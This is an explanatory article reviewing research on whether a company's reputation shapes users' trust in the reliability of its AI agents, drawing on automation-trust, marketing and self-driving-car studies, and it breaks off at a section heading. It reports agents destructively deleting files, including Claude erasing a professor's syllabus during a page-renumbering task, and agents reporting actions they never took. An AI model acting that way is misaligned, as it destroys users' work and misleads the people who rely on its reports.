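# Company reputation and user trust in the reliability of AI agents

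## Trust, reputation and the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, using tools such as a web browser or accounts such as the user's email. An agent's vendor is the company whose name is on it, even if another company built the underlying model. Most people who try an agent already have an opinion of the vendor from its older products, the news or friends. These opinions make up the company's reputation, and people can hold them without having used its products. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), consumer research and computer science have studied whether a company's reputation changes how reliable people think its automated products are, and whether it should.

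Suppose someone planning a weekend away lets Google's AI Mode book the hotel. *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* (Sood, 2026) reported in August that users in the United States can choose a room there and pay with Google Pay. In November Google added a Task mode to its Gemini assistant. According to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026), it telephones businesses to make appointments and completes purchases, using the user's email, calendar, passwords and payment cards. The user can set a spending cap beforehand. The traveller has never tried either product, but has used Google's search, maps and email for perhaps fifteen years, and they mostly worked. How much can the traveller conclude from that about whether an agent will book the right room for the right night?

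Claude, Anthropic's AI agent, deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes after being asked to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. One case can't establish a failure rate for Claude or any other agent, but it shows what users can lose when an agent makes a mistake.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

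Most work on automation uses the definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which with an AI agent means handing over the task, accepting the result, or leaving the result unchecked. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

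People also rely on things they don't trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many software developers doubt the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. They criticise studies that treat the share of suggestions a developer accepts as a measure of trust. So people who say in a survey that they trust a famous company's agent don't necessarily check its work less.

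Overreliance means accepting wrong results or leaving results unchecked. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also includes giving an AI system decisions it should not make. This wider definition suits agents, because delegating is most of what their users do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice, under-reliance. People seldom overrely on purpose. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), overreliance usually results from a mismatch between what the user expects and what the system can do.

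Calibration is how closely a user's trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user who trusts an agent that succeeds 60% of the time about as much as one that succeeds 95% of the time has poor resolution. A user who trusts the whole system equally, whatever the task, has low functional specificity.

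Users seem to do fairly well at adjusting their trust in an agent to the task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The students let it act freely when finding files and planning a schedule. When it had to send an email to a professor, trust fell to 3.10 on a five-point scale, the lowest of any task, and the wish for the agent to ask first rose to 4.65. The study was small and its participants were technically minded, but it points to a limit on the usefulness of reputation. The vendor's name is the same on every task, so it does little to help users tell safe tasks from risky ones unless the company is known for that particular task.

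### Where reputation comes in

Reputation affects trust mainly in its early stages. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust in fully automated driving systems* (Cui, Tu and Itoh, 2023) follows a framework with several stages. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust, which comes from culture, age, personality and early experience. Initial trust forms when the person knows about the product but hasn't used it, so it depends on indirect information such as reputation. Ongoing trust forms during use, and post-task trust is the person's trust after the task is over.

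Indirect information can have a powerful effect even when it is false. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, which is sensible. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this slowing. That gossip was about the warning system itself, though, and a vendor's reputation is less direct information about a system.

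The initial stage of trust can also last beyond the first use. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) argues that a driver's experience should be measured by the range of situations they have met, and not by time or distance alone. By that measure, someone whose agent has booked twenty hotel rooms without trouble is still a beginner with it when an airline cancels their flight, and may fall back on their opinion of the company behind the agent.

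The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 that people base trust on ability, integrity and benevolence, and both Lee and See and Baltes and colleagues build on their model. Ability is competence in a given domain, integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and benevolence is goodwill towards that person. A company may be known for one of these qualities without the others. A firm with a superb record in web search has shown ability at ranking pages, which is a different skill from changing a flight without paying for it twice. Another may handle its customers' data scrupulously but sell an agent that fails at a third of its tasks. A vendor could also offer a very capable booking agent but take a commission from the hotels, which gives users a reason to doubt its benevolence.

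A single agent can also show ability without integrity. Pochampally and colleagues found that students regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the output a success. The agent had done something they would not have authorised.

Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. If so, users have to look at the vendor to judge an agent's benevolence, that is, whose interests it serves. They can, at least in principle, judge how often it works by looking at the agent itself. A company's reputation may well be better evidence of its agent's benevolence than of its reliability.

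### Why an agent's reliability is hard to judge

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can look it up, but an agent takes a long series of actions, many of which the user never sees. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that reading the final output does not reliably catch the errors. An agent may silently edit or delete files. It may also invent a tool that doesn't exist or misreport what a real one returned, and that mistake then affects the rest of the plan. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

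Users can't safely rely on an agent's own report instead of checking its work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work and found 6,623 instances. In about a tenth of these, the agent reported actions it had never taken. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files untouched after reporting otherwise. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they rated as more serious tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, mostly from people in software and research, so they don't measure what users actually miss, but they do suggest that an agent can seem more reliable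 to its users than it is.

An agent's reliability is how often, how consistently and how safely it completes a given kind of task. A success rate measures only how often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency (whether repeating a task gives the same result), robustness (whether the agent copes with a reworded request or a faulty tool), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). The paper leaves safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

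Their measure of consistency shows why the success rate isn't enough. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of repeated runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time and get very different scores. If one always completes the same 80 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 20, every task scores 1. If the other succeeds 80% of the time on every task, each task scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second may fail on any run.

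Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They ran each model five times on each task and found low consistency of outcome in all 15. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, so the exact levels will have changed since. Even so, a user who gets one good result from an agent has only weak evidence that the next will be good.

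### An agent that succeeds on 80 tasks in 100

Evidence that a company's name raised people's trust in an agent does not show that the name misled them. In an invented example, an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks. One group of users isn't shown the company's name and expects 76 successes on average, while another group sees the name and expects 90. The name raised the average expectation by 14 successes, turning an underestimate of 4 into an overestimate of 10.

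Suppose different users judge the same agent. They expect 60 successes when they don't know the company's name, perhaps because they have read about deleted files, and 78 when they do. The name has a larger effect on these users than on the first group, and it makes their estimate almost exactly right.

| | Real successes | Expected without the name | Expected with the name | Effect of the name | Error without the name | Error with the name |
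|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful users | 80 | 76 | 90 | +14 | −4 | +10 |
| Wary users | 80 | 60 | 78 | +18 | −20 | −2 |

A name that raises expectations improves average calibration whenever the real figure lies above the midpoint between users' expectations with and without the name. For the hopeful users the midpoint is 83, so with a real figure of 80 the name makes their calibration worse. For the wary users it is 69, so the name improves their calibration. An experiment that shows the name to some people and hides it from others measures only the effect of the name, the 14 or the 18. Researchers must also test the agent to learn whether that effect is a mistake. Averages can also hide individual errors. If half of a group expects 60 successes and half expects 100, the average matches the real figure of 80, but nobody in the group is calibrated.

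Users' behavior may follow yet another pattern. Suppose users stop checking results once they expect at least 85 successes. Seeing the company's name raises hopeful users' expectations less than wary users', but enough to reach that threshold, so the hopeful users stop checking and miss the agent's 20 failures. Wary users' expectations rise from 60 to 78, and they keep checking as before.

### Three views of a good name

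On one view, a company's good reputation leads people to expect too much of its AI agent. Users who admire the company's other products come to trust the agent too, which researchers call trust transfer. Those products are poor evidence of how reliable the agent is, so these users delegate more and check less than they should.

Others hold that a company's good reputation is reasonable evidence that its agent is reliable. A company with many customers to lose has reason to test its agent and fix the faults, so a new user who knows nothing else about the agent will guess better by considering the company's reputation.

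Another view is that a company's reputation determines how much users trust its agent at first, but their experience of the agent's successes and failures soon outweighs that reputation, so a wrong first impression does little lasting harm.

The first disagreement is over how much trust passes from company to agent. The worry about inflated expectations is justified only if a good deal of trust passes, which is uncertain. Lee and See cite research on employees whose trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on its support and fairness. People may likewise think well of a company but judge its agent on other grounds.

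Whether users should transfer their trust in a company to its agents depends partly on whether vendors' agents differ much in reliability. Drawing on philosophy, Baltes and colleagues call trust well-grounded if it matches the facts and justified if it rests on good evidence. A person can have either without the other. The wary users who expected 78 successes had nearly well-grounded trust, but only by luck if the company's fame had nothing to do with how it builds agents.

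How long the effect lasts depends on what users learn from use. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people believe an AI system is more accurate after it succeeds and less accurate after it fails, but that these beliefs often lag behind its real performance. Users can't learn from failures they don't notice, and they forget some of those they do. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific delegation failure unprompted, but when the researchers presented 23 kinds of failure in scenarios, each kind was familiar to at least one user.

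A company's reputation may also change what users think of an agent without changing whether they use it. *Belief Updating and Delegation* describes a long-standing model in which people delegate a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in doing it themselves. In that model, a famous company name changes behaviour only for users whose trust and self-confidence are already nearly equal. Someone who would never let software email their professor can trust the software slightly more because of the name and still write the email themselves.

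## The case that a good name makes people expect too much

If a famous vendor's name inflates trust in its agents, people's opinions of products such as its search engine or spreadsheets must affect how well they expect its agents to book hotels. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have described several ways this could happen. Each explanation predicts something different about when the name should matter most, so evidence against one need not count against the others.

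### Trust transfer

Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links*, define trust transfer as initially trusting something unknown because of its relationship with something one already trusts, such as a well-known organisation. Katherine Stewart tested the idea on websites in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003). When one site linked to another, participants were more inclined to think that the two organisations did business together and were similar, and these impressions increased their trust in the linked site. A picture of a building, which suggested that an online seller also had a physical shop, also raised people's stated intention to buy.

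A vendor and its own agent are much closer than two linked websites. Gemini's Task mode carries Google's name and works with the user's own email and calendar. The theory therefore predicts that much of the traveller's trust in Google will transfer to it, and that less would transfer to a small firm's agent that Google only recommended. Researchers could test this by telling some people that the vendor built an agent, others that the vendor bought the firm that built it, and others that the vendor only resells it. If people expected the same reliability in every case, trust transfer would be a poor explanation of the name's effect. Resemblance should also matter, but the prediction is less clear because a search engine returns a page of links, while an agent may spend the user's money.

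In *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Renner, Lins and colleagues (2021) tested for trust transfer in AI using valid survey responses from 379 online workers in the United States. Each participant chose an AI company and a carmaker that they knew, liked and trusted, then read that the two had partnered on a self-driving car. People who trusted the AI company more also trusted the car's provider more. After the researchers controlled for how trusting each person was in general, the path coefficient was 0.345, meaning that people whose trust in the AI company was one standard deviation higher had, on average, about a third of a standard deviation more trust in the car's provider.

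Everyone in the survey read about the same close partnership, so the survey can't show whether a closer tie passes on more trust. It also related trust in one company to trust in another, and trust in one technology to trust in another, but did not separately estimate the step from trust in a company to trust in a technology, which is the concern with agents. Still, participants' trust in a provider and their trust in its technology were so strongly related that Renner and colleagues had trouble telling the two apart statistically. This gives the concern some support, because people who barely separate a company from its product are likely to carry their opinion of one over to the other. Experiments that change the brand on driving automation come closer to testing whether trust in a company affects trust in its technology.

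### The name as a shortcut

Judging an agent by its record takes more work than judging it by its company's name. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1981, describes two routes to persuasion. People on the central route weigh the arguments, while people on the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source. People tend to take the central route when they have the motivation and ability to think carefully.

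Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), showed 160 students an advertisement for an invented disposable razor. Half expected to choose a razor as a free gift, which gave them a reason to care, and the other half expected to choose toothpaste. Some students read strong arguments, such as the claim that the razor gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, and others read weak ones, such as the claim that it floats. The advertisement showed either sports stars or ordinary Californians.

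Among the students who expected toothpaste, the stars improved opinions of the razor. With the weak arguments, its average rating rose from −0.12 to 1.21 on a scale from −4 to 4. Among the students about to choose a razor, the stars made no significant difference and the quality of the arguments mattered far more. The stars also had no significant effect on how likely students said they were to buy the razor, so people's attitudes toward a product may not show how much they will rely on it.

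If a vendor's name influences people the way the sports stars did, it should matter most for small errands and for people who can't interpret a success rate. Someone about to hand over passwords and a payment card has good reason to think carefully, but may still rely on the name if the vendor publishes no figures on how reliably its agent books hotels. If people with a lot at stake and clear test results relied on the name as much as everyone else, that would count against the shortcut explanation.

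Comparing a company's name with sports stars may also understate how relevant the name is. Petty and colleagues chose sports stars as their cue because students considered them irrelevant to the merits of a razor. In an earlier experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, good-looking people in a shampoo advertisement swayed both involved and uninvolved students, and the researchers suspected that the models' hair had served as evidence about the shampoo. Careful users might treat a company's name the same way, so an effect of the name doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking.

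Careless users can also start paying attention. Maheswaran and Chaiken found that people with an unimportant task examined messages closely only when the pieces of information they received conflicted. By that logic, a person who vaguely admires a vendor may look into its agent after reading that it deleted someone's files, but not after reading another favourable review.

Relying on a name may also stop people from learning what makes a product good. Van Osselaer and Alba (2000) tested this in *Consumer Learning and Brand Equity* by showing 40 students descriptions of whitewater rafts. In one version, every good raft had one brand name and a tubular floor, while every poor raft had another brand name and a different floor, so brand and floor predicted quality equally well. Students who learned about both together relied mainly on the floor. The share of rafts they judged to be good was 73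 percentage points higher for tubular floors than for the other kind, but only 28 points higher for the good brand than for the other. Other students first saw four rafts described only by brand. When the floor was included later, it made a difference of 19 points to their judgments, while the brand made a difference of 69.

Psychologists call this blocking: once one clue predicts the outcome, people learn little about the next. A physical feature that students learned about first blocked learning about the floor about as strongly as a brand did, so the effect isn't peculiar to brands. The order of the clues mattered, and with an agent the company's name usually comes first. Someone who has learned over fifteen years that Google's name goes with products that work may take little notice of whether an agent shows a preview before it pays. However, the groups were small, and students who met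 both clues at once preferred the feature to the brand by a wide margin. This suggests that showing people information about the agent as early as the company's name could reduce blocking.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how army officers who rated a subordinate highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others. He called this the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises people's judgement of a separate quality. Unlike trust transfer, which starts from trust in the company, a halo could come from anything people admire about it, such as well-designed phones or generous parental leave. *Trust in Branded Autonomous Vehicles & Performance Expectations*, which offers a theoretical framework but no experiment, similarly proposes that people judge branded autonomous vehicles partly by the brand's personality.

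Researchers could test for a halo effect by improving people's opinion of a vendor on something unrelated to its agent, then asking how many bookings in 100 they expect the agent to get right. If the answer didn't change, the halo effect could explain little of what people expect from the agent.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a similar effect within a single AI system. People expected a system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and were slow to learn where each system was strong or weak. If the same holds for agents, a user who has seen an agent write good summaries would also expect it to make good bookings. The experiment didn't test the further step of whether admiring a company leads people to expect good bookings from its agent.

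People also distinguish between tasks. The computer science students who used OpenClaw trusted it much less to email a professor than to find files, and a strong halo effect would have prevented that difference. Abilities are also somewhat correlated in reality. A company that tests its spreadsheets carefully may test its agents carefully as well. Expecting abilities to go together is a mistake only to the extent that the expectation is stronger than the facts justify.

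### Whether an agent fits a search engine

A brand extension is a new kind of product that a company sells under an established name. Aaker and Keller (1990), in *Consumer Evaluations of Brand Extensions*, found that people rated an extension more highly if they thought well of the original brand and saw a fit between the old product and the new one. They considered three kinds of fit: people use the products together, one can replace the other, or making them takes the same skills.

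A booking agent fits well with a search engine because people use both to plan trips. A traveller would look up the hotel on a map before the agent books it, and the agent replaces an evening of searching. An agent that drafts and files documents fits with an office suite in the same way. But the skills needed to build the older product may not carry over to the agent, since a word processor doesn't choose which files to delete without the user. Users can see that the products are related, but they can't easily see whether building them takes the same skills. If they assume it does because the products are related, the company's name will raise their expectations for reasons that have little to do with reliability. This seems to be the most persuasive of the explanations for agents, though nobody appears to have tested it on them directly.

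Aaker and Keller also found that people rated brand extensions higher when they didn't think the new product was too easy to make, and few people think agents are too easy to make. But when an extension had unwelcome associations, explaining the new product's features helped more than reminding people of the original brand. So people were willing to consider the product itself once someone described it to them.

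The American Marketing Association's *Brand Extensions Often Fail* (2023) introduces a meta-analysis of research from 1990 to 2020 and calls the earlier findings on brand strength and fit mixed. As its title says, many extensions fail, so a strong name can't be enough to sell every product that carries it. This research mostly concerns how much people like a new product, which is a looser judgement than how often they expect it to work. If fit explains why a good name raises expectations, a search company's name should raise the expected success rate of a booking agent more than an equally admired shoe company's name would.

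### Hard proofs and easy errands

People may also misread what an AI system has achieved. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI much as they would judge a pupil in an exam. A pupil who solves the hardest problem can presumably solve the easy ones, so a hard success is strong evidence of ability, and an easy mistake is strong evidence against it. This works for pupils because they tend to find the same things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux call its extension to AI "human projection" and write it as a weighted average:

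perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a person knows exactly which tasks are hard for the AI system, and at 1 they assume the same tasks are hard for it as for people.

The test used 414 multiple-choice maths problems, with difficulty measured by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023, answered just over 82% correctly and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The 911 participants, who could earn money for accurate forecasts, expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. After seeing the model solve a problem, participants raised their forecast for another problem more if the solved one was hard. The reported effect implies that seeing it solve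 a typical hard problem raised forecasts by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve a typical easy one.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) provides similar evidence. Participants saw an answer to one question and predicted whether the same respondent would get another question right. Their predictions were more accurate when the respondent was a person than when it was a language model.

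A spectacular feat should therefore raise expectations a good deal. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. Anyone who judges Claude like a pupil will be sure that it can renumber some pages, but Claude deleted the law professor's syllabus while doing that task.

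Proving a theorem and booking a hotel differ in ways that matter for reliability. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the approach to the proof until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, according to his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the result. A search for a proof has to succeed only once, and failed attempts waste little except time. A hotel booking has to be right the first time, and no proof checker can confirm that the agent chose the weekend the traveller meant. The proof is strong evidence of what Claude can do in mathematics, but it doesn't show how often Claude fails at routine errands.

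It's less certain that being impressed by an AI's proofs makes people expect more of it on everyday errands. In the part of the experiment where participants updated their forecasts, Dreyfuss and Raux always asked about another hard maths problem, because forecasts for easy ones were already close to 100%. They didn't test whether success on a hard problem changes what people expect on easy tasks, or on tasks outside mathematics. They also note that Vafa and colleagues found that people generalise from maths to physics but not to literature. Most people may think booking a hotel has even less to do with maths than literature does.

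Other experiments only partly support projection. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes three experiments in which participants rated a system that looked for people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the system missed someone, even if the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more if a human would have spotted them easily. This fits the theory, but ratings were no better when the system found fifteen people than when it found one, even though finding fifteen was more impressive.

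In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a gap that chance could explain. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more, but that hardly showed in their bids. The experiment varied failures, so it doesn't show how much a feat like the Riemann proof increases reliance.

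### Product names and marketing

Vendors can strengthen several of these effects through how they name and describe a product. Putting the company's name on an agent makes the tie between them obvious, which is the condition for trust transfer. A human name and manner may encourage people to judge the agent as they would a person. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants made 60 choices about whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. The AI system succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI system only for the hard problems. When the AI system had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up giving it both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% when it was presented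 as a neutral "black box". Several features changed at once, so the difference can't be attributed to the name alone, but it remained after 60 rounds of feedback.

Numbers in names also affect what people choose. Gunasti and Ross, in *How and When Alphanumeric Brand Names Affect Consumer Preferences*, found that more people chose a product when its name contained a higher number, such as X-200 instead of X-100, even if it was objectively inferior to the alternatives. The people who followed this rule of "the higher, the better" were those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The rule often works within one vendor's range, since a later version of a model usually improves on an earlier one, but it doesn't help compare models from different vendors, because each company numbers its models as it likes.

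Descriptions can invite the same mistakes. A headline that calls Google's AI Mode an "all-in-one travel agent" brings to mind a person who would notice if the flight landed a day after the hotel booking began. An advertised exam score can also leave customers expecting too much, even if it is true. *Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people assume a model with a top mark in a chemistry exam can handle chemistry in general, as a student with that mark could. As a counterexample, it describes a model from an earlier generation that could reliably work out (9/5)*x* + 32, the formula for turning Celsius into Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)*x* + 31.

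### Higher trust may still be too low

These mechanisms can all explain why a good name would raise trust in an agent, but none shows that users end up trusting the agent more than it deserves. In the invented example, the name brought the wary users' expectations close to the truth and misled the hopeful users. Trust transfer or a halo could explain both effects equally well.

Most of this research doesn't compare people's expectations with measured performance. Dreyfuss and Raux did, and their participants' average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, slightly below the actual figure of just over 82%. Participants did expect too much on problems that people find easy, which matters for agents if users mostly delegate tasks they consider simple. But every participant was forecasting the same company's model, so this error can't be attributed to a good name.

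The same psychology can make people trust an agent too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that was accurate overall. Some answers were wrong in ways a person might be, and others were equally useless but stranger. After the stranger answers, 39% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more humanlike ones. Similarly, a company's bad reputation could make people distrust an agent that works well.

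The argument that a good name makes people trust agents too much, rather than just more, assumes that a company's reputation is a poor guide to how reliable its agents are. Evidence about user psychology can't establish this, because it depends on how well different companies build and test their agents. If admired companies do build better agents, users who rely on the name without further thought may still have roughly the right expectations.

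## Experiments on whether trust in a company passes to its automated systems

Researchers have studied this question longest with self-driving cars, because drivers have opinions of car brands long before they buy a self-driving car from one. Participants usually judge a car they have only read about, so the results concern initial trust.

### Giving a carmaker a better or worse reputation

Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, introduced 519 people online to a car that can drive itself in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. The information participants received suggested that the system's reliability was low or high and that its brand's reputation was below average, average or above average. The researchers measured trust three times and found that both kinds of information affected it. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the reliability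 information more than others did, though they may also have paid attention to the brand. This difference fits the elaboration likelihood model.

Taking a company's reputation into account can make sense even when people have a reliability figure. If a user reads that an agent completes 90% of bookings correctly, the vendor's reputation may help them judge whether the vendor measured that figure honestly and whether anyone will refund a wrong booking. But if they already believe the figure, the reputation gives them no more information about how often the agent will succeed.

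A year earlier, *Calibration of Trust Expectancies in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Forster, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) had combined brand and reliability information with introductory videos in another online study. According to Cui and colleagues, people who received high-reliability information in that study trusted the system more, but the brand's reputation had no effect. Forster, Kraus and Martin Baumann worked on both studies, so differences in laboratory practice probably don't explain the disagreement. The videos might, since they gave participants information about the system beyond its brand. The range of brands could matter too. The later study by Kraus and colleagues included a brand with a below-average reputation, and an experiment with a narrower range could easily miss the effect.

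Chance alone may explain why the results differ. With 519 people spread evenly over three brands, a comparison of two brands has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If the real effect is smaller, it will show up in some studies of this size and not in others.

A later experiment kept the company's name the same and changed only its reputation. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers explain that half of their 575 respondents in the United States read that Toyota came second on a fictional list of the most innovative car brands, while the other half read that it came sixth. Sixth is not a bad ranking, but the second group saw Toyota's self-driving cars as riskier and were less willing to adopt them. Both groups were judging the same company, so nothing about Toyota's real cars can explain the difference.

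Being innovative is fairly closely related to being able to build a self-driving car, though, so these people weren't necessarily unreasonable. A made-up ranking for friendly customer service would have tested the halo effect more strictly. The experiment also measured perceived risk and willingness to buy, which are quite different from letting the car drive while you look at your phone.

### Why ratings of brands and cars go together

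In June 2020 Cui and colleagues asked 206 Japanese drivers how much they trusted nine real car brands, and how much they would trust a fully self-driving car from each. The path coefficient from trust in the brand to trust in the car was 0.65, nearly twice the 0.345 that Renner and colleagues found between trust in an AI company and trust in its carmaking partner. But Renner and colleagues controlled for how trusting each person was in general, and Cui and colleagues didn't, so the difference doesn't establish that a company passes more trust to its own product than to a partner.

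That omission can produce a high correlation without any transfer. Suppose one driver rates every brand and every self-driving car 6 out of 7, and another rates them all 2. Trust in brands and trust in cars would correlate perfectly, but neither driver would trust any car more because of its brand. The surveyed drivers also answered the questions about each car straight after those about its brand. Someone who has just agreed that a brand "will not let me down" may feel odd calling its car undependable a minute later.

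The averages for each brand avoid part of this problem. Every driver rated every brand, so a generally trusting driver raises all the averages and not the differences between them. Cui and colleagues hid the brands' names behind numbers and gave the averages for five of them, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Brand | Trust in the brand | Trust in its self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Brand 1 (Japan) | 4.75 | 3.91 |
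| Brand 2 (Japan) | 4.48 | 3.74 |
| Brand 3 (Japan) | 3.72 | 3.36 |
| Brand 5 (Germany) | 3.70 | 3.28 |
| Brand 4 (United States) | 3.15 | 3.08 |

Trust in the brand differs by 1.60 points between the most and least trusted brands, and trust in the car differs by 0.83. So about half of a brand's advantage seems to carry over to a car that doesn't exist yet. The share may be smaller for a real product, because these drivers had only the brand to judge by.

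Celmer's (2018) master's thesis, *Performance Expectations of Branded Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how closely people associated twelve car brands with words such as "integrity" and "deceptive", and how safe they expected each brand's self-driving cars to be. People expected safer cars from brands they linked to "secure" and "trustworthiness", and less safe cars from brands they linked to "harmful" and "suspicious". Surprisingly, they also expected less safe cars from brands they linked to "familiar".

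Familiarity seemed to help in Japan, where drivers in a second survey by Cui and colleagues wrote down 163 words about the most trusted brand and only 49 about the least trusted. Celmer also cites a 2013 study by Carlson and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving car from a well-known brand more than one from an unknown brand. Being well known probably helps a company against an unknown competitor, but among well-known companies, what people have heard about each one matters more than how familiar it is.

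### The maker's skill and the maker's intentions

A company's reputation usually mixes opinions about its skill with opinions about its honesty. *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* (Hurst and Sintov, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the two. Each of the 938 participants, all in the United States, read one of eight messages about either a self-driving vehicle or its manufacturer. The messages described their subject as competent or incompetent, and as open and concerned for passengers' safety or the opposite. Participants then rated their intention to use such vehicles and their support for policies that favour them.

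Describing the vehicle as competent raised people's intention to use it by 0.60 points, while describing the manufacturer as competent raised it by only 0.22 points, which could be due to chance. The messages about the manufacturer did change people's opinion of the company, raising ratings of its competence from 4.21 to 5.61. That was a bigger change than the vehicle messages made to ratings of the vehicle's competence.

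Messages about good intentions raised the intention to use the vehicles from 4.34 to 4.76 overall, but whether the message was about the vehicle or its manufacturer made no significant difference.

The contrast over competence is a little less certain than it looks, because the gap between 0.60 and 0.22 fell just short of statistical significance. The equivalent gap for policy support (0.45 against 0.12) was significant. The manufacturer was also unnamed, and reading one paragraph about an anonymous firm's expertise is weaker evidence of competence than using a search engine that has worked for fifteen years. Still, if the same holds for AI, a vendor's reputation for good intentions may attract more users to its agent than its reputation for engineering does.

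In an earlier survey of 1,691 people, Hurst and Sintov found that belief in the manufacturer's integrity did not predict people's intention to use self-driving vehicles. This does not necessarily contradict the experiment, because the survey analysis also controlled for what people thought of the vehicle itself. If people trust a vehicle because they trust its maker, controlling for their opinion of the vehicle removes that effect.

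### What product names lead drivers to expect

A feature's name can change people's expectations independently of the company's name. *What's in a Name* (2017) describes an online survey about names for driver-assistance systems. People associated names containing "Cruise" with lower levels of automation. Names containing "Assist" seemed to leave them unsure whether the system was assisting the driver or the reverse.

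Differences in product names make comparisons between companies harder to interpret. Tesla sells a system called Autopilot, so a survey that compares it with another carmaker's "Assist" system varies both the company and the product name. Comparisons of AI products have the same problem when one vendor sells an "assistant" and another sells an "agent". The word "assistant" is also as ambiguous for software as it is for cars, because users can't tell from it whether they are supposed to check the system's work.

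### The same chatbot under two names

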